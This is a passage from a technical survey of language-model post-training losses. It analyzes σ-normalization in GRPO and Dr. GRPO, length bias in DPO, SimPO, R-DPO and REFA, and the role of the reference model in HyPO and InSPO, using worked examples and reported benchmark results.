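If all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and σ are both zero. The ε in the denominator prevents division by zero, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Removing the division would not change this, because subtracting the mean already makes every advantage zero.

Suppose a checker gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one, and let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The probability that all $G$ answers get the same reward is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight answers, this is 0.8% at $p$ = 0.5 and 92% at $p$ = 0.01. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of 8, 44% of groups would have identical rewards and so give no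 signal, and at 64, 17% still would.

The share can grow during training as the model masters more prompts. In *PAPO* (2026), it rose from about 40% to 69% of samples on Qwen2.5-7B. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full.

### The arcsine objective

With right-or-wrong rewards, the division by σ also has a simple effect on what training maximizes. The expected reward on a prompt is $p$, so the plain policy gradient follows $\nabla p$ on average. In a large group, σ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO therefore follows

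$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big),$$

because, by the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p = 2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Bay and Yearick credit this result to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025). Without the division, the objective is $p$ itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops both this division and GRPO's division by response length.

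GRPO weights a small improvement in a prompt's success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$, so raising the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point counts about five times as much on the harder prompt. The weight is symmetric about $p = 0.5$, so it is also about 10 at $p = 0.99$.

These values describe very large groups, and typical groups are small. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the exact objective for any group size. Its derivative gives these weights, with ε = 0:

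| Success rate | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 2 | Dr. GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |

In groups of eight, the division favors the hard prompt over the medium one by a factor of only 1.4, down from 5. A group with at least one right and one wrong answer has a σ of at least 0.33, so the divisor stays well above the 0.10 that the large-group formula gives at $p$ = 0.01. In groups of two, every mixed pair has the same σ, so the division only doubles the step. Dividing by σ therefore loses no information in groups of two when rewards are right-or-wrong, but it loses the most at that size when rewards are continuous. Davis and Recht also find that a larger ε moves the objective toward $p$.

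Even with the extra weight, hard prompts do not dominate the update. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a group of $G$ answers with $k$ right, the GRPO update is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, an even split has a factor of 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it, while a single right answer has 0.33 and 0.11. If the gradient differences are of similar size, evenly split groups have the largest updates either way, and the division narrows their relative lead.

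Bay and Yearick calculate that prompts in Big-Math with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total gradient under GRPO with large groups, compared with 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

### The same pair in different groups

Gaikwad's procedure, Opal, cannot reduce GRPO to a canonical form because the weight on a pair of responses depends on the rest of the group. The first two rows below are Gaikwad's example, in which two responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6.

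| Rewards in the group | σ | Advantage at 1.0 | Advantage at 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

(Gaikwad rounds σ to 0.45 in the second row and gets a difference of 0.89.) The third row also has four responses but gives the same difference as the first, so the change in the second row comes from the group's spread, not its size. Subtracting the mean without dividing would leave the difference at 0.4 in all three rows. The response with a reward of 0.6 would still have a negative advantage in the first group and a positive one in the second, because the change of sign comes from subtracting the mean.

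### Experiments without the division

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy and produced much shorter incorrect answers. They also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and averaged 51.4% over five benchmarks. The starting model averaged 38.2% with its best prompt format, and two other models of the same size trained with reinforcement learning averaged 46.6% and 48.0%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dividing by σ, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by length and the other models used different training recipes.

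Bay and Yearick isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, but in a simulation. They simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single trainable parameter that sets its success rate, and took the starting difficulties from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Since the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update, so GRPO would have an advantage at equal learning rates even without its extra weight on hard prompts. The simulated prompts share no parameters, so progress on one cannot help or hurt another.

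Results from language models with right-or-wrong rewards conflict:

- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 0.85 without the division and 0.60 with it. At 3 billion, it was 0.84 without and 0.86 with.
- Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found the opposite at 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, where dividing by each prompt's σ did better than not dividing. At 7 billion, the difference was not statistically significant.
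- *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared dividing within each group, dividing within each minibatch and not dividing, and found no significant difference in performance or in the growth of response length.

The best learning rate probably differs between the versions, which could explain some of the disagreement. The evidence against the division is more consistent for continuous rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* replaced the division with multiplication by a fixed factor of 6, and rewards rose faster and peaked higher.

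A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found this more robust. It still removes a scale common to all prompts, but every prompt now has the same divisor, so a reward difference of 0.01 on one prompt no longer counts as much as a difference of 1 on another.

### Bias or a different objective

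Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". They derive the policy gradient of expected reward and find no σ in it. If the goal is average accuracy, they are right to call the weighting a bias, because GRPO's update follows the gradient of a different objective.

Ge and colleagues defend the division as a way of choosing step sizes. They prove that a prompt's objective curves less when its reward variance is small, so training can safely take larger steps on that prompt, and dividing by σ does this automatically. Their convergence bound for GRPO is better than their bound for the plain policy gradient when σ, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A single prompt's σ is below 0.4 when its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and orthogonal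 gradients across prompts, so that a step on one prompt has no effect on the others.

Under that last assumption, the model never has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another, and the weights affect only how fast it learns each one. Davis and Recht similarly point out that if a model can answer every question correctly, doing so maximizes $p$, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ and any other increasing function of $p$. They compare the dispute to the choice between log loss and hinge loss in classification, and see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself.

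The choice matters more when a model can't master everything. Suppose it can raise either one prompt's success rate from 1% to 5% or another's from 50% to 56%. Average accuracy favors the second, with a gain of 0.06 against 0.04, while the arcsine objective favors the first, with a gain of 0.25 against 0.12. One can defend this as a way to make progress on hard problems, and Bay and Yearick regard the division as a modeling choice that depends on the goal. But the arcsine objective also gives a gain of 0.25 for going from 95% to 99%, so it favors perfecting what the model can nearly always do as well. By contrast, Davis and Recht show that training only on sampled correct answers maximizes something close to the logarithm of $p$, which gives each prompt a weight of $1/p$. This weight is 100 at a success rate of 1% and about 1 at 99%, so only hard prompts get extra weight.

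## Response length in DPO and SimPO

DPO scores a response by summing its tokens' log-ratios, while SimPO averages their log-probabilities. Summing makes the loss depend on response length even when length is unrelated to quality. Averaging removes this effect but has other side effects, and experiments have given mixed results on whether it produces better models.

### Two sources of length bias

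Models trained on preferences tend to write longer answers, partly because the labels favor length. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on a version of UltraFeedback with answers graded by GPT-4, in which the chosen responses average 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235. The difference isn't necessarily a flaw in the data, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

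The other source is arithmetic, since long responses tend to have lower summed log-probabilities. If the score is this sum and the chosen response is longer, training has to inflate that response's probability to rank it first, as Meng and colleagues point out. DPO avoids this initial gap by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, so every log-ratio starts at zero. But changes during training still add up over tokens. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 0.2 to the log-ratio of a 20-token response and 0.6 to that of a 60-token one. On the UltraFeedback data, the same rise would add 0.34 to the average margin even if the model had learned nothing about which answers are better.

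*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length. Its method, LD-DPO, modifies the likelihood to reduce this sensitivity. In the paper's experiments, LD-DPO made outputs 10–40% shorter and improved performance.

A model can still learn that annotators prefer long answers after the arithmetic effect of length is removed. Suppose the reference model ends its response with probability 1% at each token, and the policy lowers this to 0.5% but otherwise matches the reference. The log-ratio is then −0.19 for a 100-token response and 0.31 for a 200-token one. Dividing by length gives −0.0019 and 0.0015, so the longer response still has the higher score.

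### A length penalty and two kinds of average

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's sums and add an explicit penalty. Their method, R-DPO, follows from subtracting α per token from the reward in the KL-regularized objective. The original reward then equals β times the log-ratio, plus α times the length, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives

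$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big).$$

The policy needs a smaller margin to reach the same loss when the chosen response is longer, because the length term accounts for part of the preference, and a larger margin when the chosen response is shorter. In the worked pair from the first section, the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 60. With α = 0.01, the length term is −0.4, which cancels the scaled margin of 0.4 and raises the loss from 0.513 to 0.693. The length term does not depend on the policy, so the two incentive coefficients remain equal, and R-DPO has the same invariance to a common log-probability shift as DPO.

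SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to win by a target margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the worked pair has a loss of 1.78, because the chosen response has the lower average log-probability per token.

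Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) uses this loss with β = 5 for a small mathematics model, so that the margin's size does not depend on the number of tokens. For the worked pair, the loss is 0.414. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) also uses length normalization in all its experiments, citing an earlier comparison that found it better than standard DPO.

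### Shifts per response and shifts per token

SimPO's incentive coefficients differ whenever the lengths do, as the first section noted. With $u$ for the number inside the logistic function, they are

$$d_w = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-u)}{|y_w|}, \qquad d_l = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-u)}{|y_l|}.$$

For the worked pair, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the two values are 0.083 and 0.028. Lowering both responses' total log-probabilities by the same amount therefore changes the SimPO loss. But if every token's log-probability falls by the same amount, both averages fall equally and the loss stays the same. The table shows each method's margin before multiplying by β and subtracting SimPO's target margin γ.

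| Change to the worked pair | DPO | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.133 | −0.30 |
| Both policy log-probabilities fall by 10 | 4 | −0.20 | −0.63 |
| Every token's policy log-probability falls by 0.5 | 24 | 0.133 | −0.30 |
| Chosen response gains 20 predictable tokens | 4 | 0.083 | 0.40 |

In the third row, every token becomes 39% less likely, yet the DPO loss drops from 0.513 to 0.087 because the rejected response has more tokens, so its total log-probability falls more. The two averaged losses do not change.

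In the last row, both models give each token added to the chosen response a log-probability of −0.1. The response's log-ratio stays at 2, so DPO's margin doesn't change. SimPO's average rises from −1.5 to −0.8, which reverses the order of the pair. Length-normalized DPO divides the same log-ratio by twice as many tokens, so its margin shrinks. DPO is therefore invariant to adding text to which both models assign the same probability. The per-token averages in SimPO and length-normalized DPO stay the same if a response gets longer at the same score per token.

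SimPO's unequal coefficients can help prevent likelihood displacement. By the condition in the first section, the chosen log-probability rises and the rejected one falls if $d_w/d_l$ lies in a range that depends on the norms of the two gradients and the cosine ρ between them. If a response's gradient norm grows in proportion to its number of tokens, the range for the worked pair at ρ = 0.6 is 1.8 to 5, which includes SimPO's ratio of 3 but not DPO's ratio of 1. Under this assumption, SimPO's ratio lies in the range for any pair of response lengths. If the norm grows only with the square root of length, as it would if different tokens had unrelated gradients, the range is 1.04 to 2.89 and both methods fall just outside it.

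Averaging also breaks DPO's connection to the KL-regularized objective. If the reward is β times the average log-ratio, up to a normalizing constant, the corresponding policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{|y|\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the same reward has a larger effect on a longer response. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, but it now changes the policy. At β = 5, for example, adding 1 multiplies the weight of a 20-token response by $e^4$ and that of a 60-token response by $e^{12}$.

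### The shortcut in REFA

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that averaging log-probability over tokens creates a new shortcut when there is no reference model. They conjecture that, for some coherent responses, the average log-probability per token rises with response length, and they found this trend on UltraFeedback with both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A likely reason is that later tokens have more context, so they are easier to predict.

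If the conjecture holds, shortening a rejected response lowers its score. Suppose cutting the 60-token response in half lowers its average log-probability from −1.2 to −1.4. The SimPO margin then improves from −0.3 to −0.1, although the model has learned nothing about why the answer was worse. Gupta and colleagues call this way of improving the margin the URSLA shortcut, for "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion". A reference model would probably show a similar trend, so subtracting its log-probabilities should cancel much of the effect.

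The trend alone doesn't establish that training takes the shortcut. On a fixed dataset, the responses keep their lengths and training changes only the probabilities of their tokens. Making a rejected response less likely tends to lower the probability of stopping where that response stopped. The shortcut is more plausible when the policy generates new responses between rounds of training, one of the settings where Gupta and colleagues test their method.

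Their remedy penalizes early stopping directly. For each response to a prompt, it adds

$$\lambda\,P(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\ L-|y|)$$

to the loss, where $P$ is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the point where the response ends, and $L$ is a target length. They set $L$ to the length of the longest response to the prompt. In the worked pair, the target is 60, so the rejected response has no penalty and the chosen one has a penalty of 40λ times its probability of stopping. The regularizer therefore encourages the model to keep writing after the better answer is complete. Other versions of the regularizer steer the model toward a chosen token budget, which can be shorter.

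REFA's main loss compares sets of good and bad responses. With one good and one bad response, it is the SimPO loss with a target margin of log γ, where γ is now REFA's weight on bad responses, so it has the same invariances. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REFA reached a win rate of 60.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Its length-controlled win rate, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, was 52.2%, which suggests that length contributed to the wins. For SimPO on the same starting model, Meng and colleagues report a win rate of 40.5% and a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, so the adjustment raised SimPO's score.

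### Length and the prompt noise scale

Variation in length can also mislead a method that estimates how noisy the annotators are. People disagree more about some prompts than others. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* learns a noise scale $q$ for each prompt. It subtracts a required margin, larger for stronger preferences, from the difference in implicit reward and divides the result by $q$:

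$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\Delta-\tau k}{q(x)}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the preference on a scale of 1 to 3, and τ converts it into units of reward. To estimate $q$, the method splits the prompts into five groups and trains five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. It computes the margins for each prompt with the policy that did not train on it, then fits a small network that predicts $q$ from the prompt. The network keeps $q$ between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1.

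The paper proves that variation in length alone can distort this estimate. In one example that meets its assumptions, the two responses in each pair have the same length. Responses are 6 or 12 tokens long for the first prompt and 7 or 10 for the second. The shorter length is twice as common for each prompt, so both average 8 tokens per response. Averaging the log-ratios per token gives every pair exactly the required margin, but summing them gives margins of 0.75 and 1.5 times the required one for the first prompt, and 0.875 and 1.25 times for the second.

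Fitting $q$ to these sums without regularization gives 1.41 for the first prompt and 0.71 for the second. A pair at the required margin then has half as much influence for the first prompt as for the second, although the annotators were equally reliable on both. With averages, every pair fits equally well at any scale, so the regularizer sets both scales to 1. The theorem doesn't show how common this distortion is in real data.

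In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on HelpSteer3, and a reward model compared each version's answers with those of a standard DPO model. These are the win rates on two sets of prompts:

| Version | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Required margins only | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| With length normalization | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| With a learned noise scale | 59.38% | 55.81% |
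| With both | 68.00% | 65.31% |

Length normalization alone added 3.9 and 1.8 points, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. Adding a learned scale to the normalized version added another 6.0 and 8.8 points. Normalization seems to matter more when the method also learns a scale, as the theorem would suggest. In that case it added 8.6 and 9.5 points, but the version without normalization took its scale from a 1-billion-parameter model, which may explain some of that gain. In the 1-billion-parameter experiments, both scales came from the same auxiliary policies, and normalization added 3.9 and 5.6 points. The best 8B model's answers were 1.5% and 3.6% shorter than DPO's, so longer answers do not explain its better results.

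### Experiments with and without averaging

Meng and colleagues compared DPO, R-DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. Starting from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B base model, the length-controlled win rates were 15.1% for DPO, 17.4% for R-DPO and 21.5% for SimPO. With the instruction-tuned version, they were 26.8%, 27.3% and 32.1%. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs, SimPO's responses were about as long as DPO's. They also report that removing length normalization from SimPO led to longer but lower-quality responses. SimPO also differs from DPO in having no reference model and adding a target margin, so its advantage over DPO can't be attributed entirely to length normalization.

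Two older methods in the same comparison, RRHF and SLiC-HF, come closer to a controlled test of averaging against summing. Both combine a hinge loss with a term that raises the chosen response's likelihood, but in the hinge RRHF averages token log-probabilities, while SLiC-HF sums them and requires a margin. On the two Mistral models, RRHF had length-controlled win rates of 11.6% and 25.3%, compared with 10.9% and 24.1% for SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems, with 7.3% and 18.9% against RRHF's 5.8% and 18.1%. These differences are much smaller than the gap between either method and SimPO.

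Huang and colleagues tested length normalization within a single method, their DPO variant AttentionPO. AttentionPO prompts the model to judge which response is better and weights each token's log-ratio based on the model's attention to that token. The weights sum to one, and the standard version multiplies the weighted average by the response's length to restore the scale of a sum. The length-normalized version omits this multiplication.

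| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Standard AttentionPO | With length normalization |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.06% | 44.59% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 58.29% | 55.69% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 60.77% | 62.00% |

They also raised β from 0.005 to 2.0. Responses in this dataset average about 361 tokens, and the old β multiplied by that length is 1.8, close to the new value, so the change in β is probably not the main cause of the losses. The data may have had little length bias to remove, since chosen responses average 357 tokens and rejected ones 366. Huang and colleagues suspect that normalization hurts because it optimizes the average reward per token when the goal is a high total reward. The two AlpacaEval scores moved in opposite directions, which would be consistent with shorter answers that score lower unless the score is adjusted for length.

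Length normalization doesn't necessarily keep answers short. Prignano and colleagues used length-normalized DPO to train a model on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. In evaluations with a limit of 128,000 tokens, this training improved the model's scores on all seven mathematics benchmarks, by 4.2 to 9.5 points. With a limit of 64,000, it improved three scores and lowered four. Doubling the limit had added at most 2.5 points to any score before the training, but added between 5.6 and 13.8 afterwards. The model had most likely begun to write much longer solutions, many of which exceeded the smaller limit, although some settings also differed between the two evaluations. They don't report a run with summed log-ratios, so it is unclear whether averaging helped.

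### Side effects of a length penalty

R-DPO's penalty comes from an objective that subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of objective with reinforcement learning in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a reward model's score minus λ for every 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each value of λ.

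| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses, but the model also became less accurate and more confident. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favor confident answers.

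A low correlation between reward and length can also be misleading. One re-evaluation tested a published calibration method that removes the part of the reward that length predicts. Averaged over five reward models, the size of the correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers after calibration, and for three of them this correlation was larger in size than the original one. A single correction had removed the overall trend but not the effect of length on the choice between answers to the same question, which is where it matters. Using the calibrated rewards to pick the best of several responses lowered length-controlled win rates for two reward models and raised them for two others.

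### When length is part of quality

Length invariance is justified when length varies for reasons unrelated to quality. The same answer may take more tokens in one language than in another, or one writer may simply be wordier. A loss that treats these extra tokens as evidence about quality fits noise. But length is part of quality when a user asks for a one-sentence summary, when a proof needs every step, or when a medical answer needs a warning. Removing the effect of length in these cases removes some of what the annotators were judging. Labels alone can't separate the two cases, because a preference for the longer answer looks the same whether or not the extra text was useful. Comparisons between answers of similar length would help, as would pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer.

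The choice between sums and averages also depends on how a difference in quality is spread across the response. Suppose one wrong step makes a solution worse, and training lowers that step's log-ratio by 4 and leaves the rest unchanged. This adds 4 to a summed margin at any length, but it adds only 0.067 to an averaged margin if the solution has 60 tokens and 0.00067 if it has 6,000. A difference in tone or clarity that runs through the whole response contributes more to a sum as length grows, but contributes the same amount to an average. Averaging therefore suits preferences about style better than it suits long solutions that fail at a single step.

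## Changing the reference model

SimPO uses no reference model, but in DPO, changing the reference model changes the loss on almost every pair. Some researchers consider this dependence a flaw and have designed losses that limit or remove it. Others argue that a policy should depend on its reference because the reference contains information that the preference pairs lack.

### The reference gap

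The DPO margin is the difference between two gaps:

$$\Delta = \Delta_\pi - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad \Delta_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The reference model is frozen, so the reference gap $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed offset for each pair, while the policy gap $\Delta_\pi$ changes during training. A developer can compute the reference gaps in advance and then unload the reference model, as Wu and Echarghaoui did in experiments with seven references. Two reference models with the same gaps on the training pairs lead to the same training run, however much they differ on other text.

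The gradient raises the policy gap with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\pi-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, therefore describe the reference model as a way to weight the data. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so the sigmoid is 0.5 for every pair. The weight then falls as the policy gap rises relative to the reference gap. If the reference favors the chosen response, the gradient stays strong until the policy favors that response even more. If the reference favors the rejected response, the gradient can fade while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

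### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this early fading "premature satisfaction". In the paper's example, β is 1, the reference gap is −3 and the policy gap is −1. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, but the margin is already 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.119. The table keeps the policy gap at −1 and varies the reference.

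| Reference gap | DPO margin | Weight in DPO | Weight in HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

At β = 0.1, the sigmoid has the same values when the gaps are ten times as large. Gaps of that size are common for whole responses, such as the reference gap of 38 in the worked pair from the first section.

An earlier experiment shows how often DPO leaves the reference model's ranking of two responses unchanged. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback. Before training, the model gave the chosen response the higher log-probability in 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO at β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly, but the policy's log-probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. At β = 0.01, where margins can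 grow further before the gradient fades, the figures were 75.1% and 60.5%.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), replaces a negative reference gap with zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\pi - \max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big).$$

On pairs that the reference ranks correctly, this is the DPO loss. On the others, the loss does not depend on the reference, and the gradient stays strong until the policy ranks them correctly. A better reference would not have the same effect. Even when the reference was a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO, about 45% of UltraFeedback training pairs had a negative gap.

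With only the clipping changed, HyPO raised the share of evaluation pairs the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses the SimPO-trained reference and requires an extra margin of 10. On Llama-3, this full version scored an average of 8.9 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and clipping alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

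The reference gap may be negative only because the rejected response is shorter and so has the higher log-probability. Clipping then pushes the policy toward the longer response. With the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the full version of HyPO raised the raw win rate from 31.4% to 47.9% but the length-controlled win rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%, so longer answers probably explain part of the gain. The gap may also be negative because the reference ranks the responses correctly and the label is wrong. In that case, with the values in the first row of the table, HyPO would push six times as hard as DPO in the wrong direction. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise.

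### InSPO's invariance criterion

HyPO still uses the reference on some pairs. In *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025) argue that the optimal policy should not depend on the reference or the link function at all, because human preferences are ordinal and the result of training should reflect how people rank responses.

They test this criterion on an objective that averages $\Psi(p(y\succ y'\mid x))$, where $y$ is sampled from the policy and $y'$ from the reference. This is the general objective behind IPO, without the KL penalty. $\Psi$ is again the log-odds for the logistic link function and the probability itself for IPO.

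Suppose the policy can write G or H, and the reference supplies competitors J and K. Annotators prefer G to J 90% of the time and G to K 20% of the time. They prefer H to each competitor 56% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always writes the response with the higher average score.

| Ψ | Share of J and K | Score of G | Score of H | Optimal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50%, 50% | 0.55 | 0.56 | H |
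| Log-odds | 50%, 50% | 0.41 | 0.24 | G |
| Probability | 90%, 10% | 0.83 | 0.56 | G |

Changing either the function or the reference reverses the choice, so the criterion fails. But no Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the higher reward beats any given competitor more often than the other response does, so it has the higher score for any increasing Ψ and any mix of competitors. The reference here also supplies competitors, instead of an offset as in the DPO margin.

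Li and colleagues restore invariance by letting the policy condition on the competing response as well as the prompt. For each $y'$, the best policy $\pi^*(y\mid x,y')$ gives the response most likely to beat it. Neither an increasing function nor how often the reference supplies $y'$ changes which response that is. According to their theorem, this policy is invariant to both the function and the reference, and scores at least as well as any policy that doesn't condition on the competitor. In the example, it answers J with G and K with H. When the competitors are equally common, its average win rate is 73%, compared with 56% for the best fixed response.

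### InSPO's training loss and the deployed model

To train such a policy, Li and colleagues put each response in the context of the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InSPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

They derive this loss from an objective that has a KL penalty, whereas the invariance theorem concerns one without it. The loss contains the same reference gap as DPO. If annotators prefer the chosen response with probability $p$, the loss on the pair is lowest where

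$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,y_l)}{\pi(y_l\mid x,y_w)} = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With InSPO, raising the reference gap from −3 to 3 raises the optimal policy gap by 6, as in DPO. The optimal margin also still depends on the link function, because the InSPO version of IPO keeps the squared loss.

The theorem applies even less at deployment, where users provide only a prompt and the model has no competing response to condition on. Li and colleagues appeal to "learning using privileged information", the idea that information available only in training can still improve the weights a model uses later. But the loss contains no term for $\pi(y\mid x)$, so any benefit depends on the model generalizing from inputs with a competing response to inputs without one. The deployed model also belongs to the class of policies in the counterexamples, which have to choose between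 G and H without knowing the competing response.

Li and colleagues applied the method to five losses and trained on UltraFeedback. Each cell shows the original loss's score, followed by the score of its InSPO version.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 20.3, 28.8 | 16.2, 18.5 | 35.6, 37.7 | 30.5, 32.8 |
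| ORPO | 24.5, 24.6 | 20.8, 21.5 | 28.5, 35.7 | 25.8, 25.5 |
| R-DPO | 27.3, 29.1 | 16.1, 19.0 | 41.1, 41.0 | 33.1, 35.0 |
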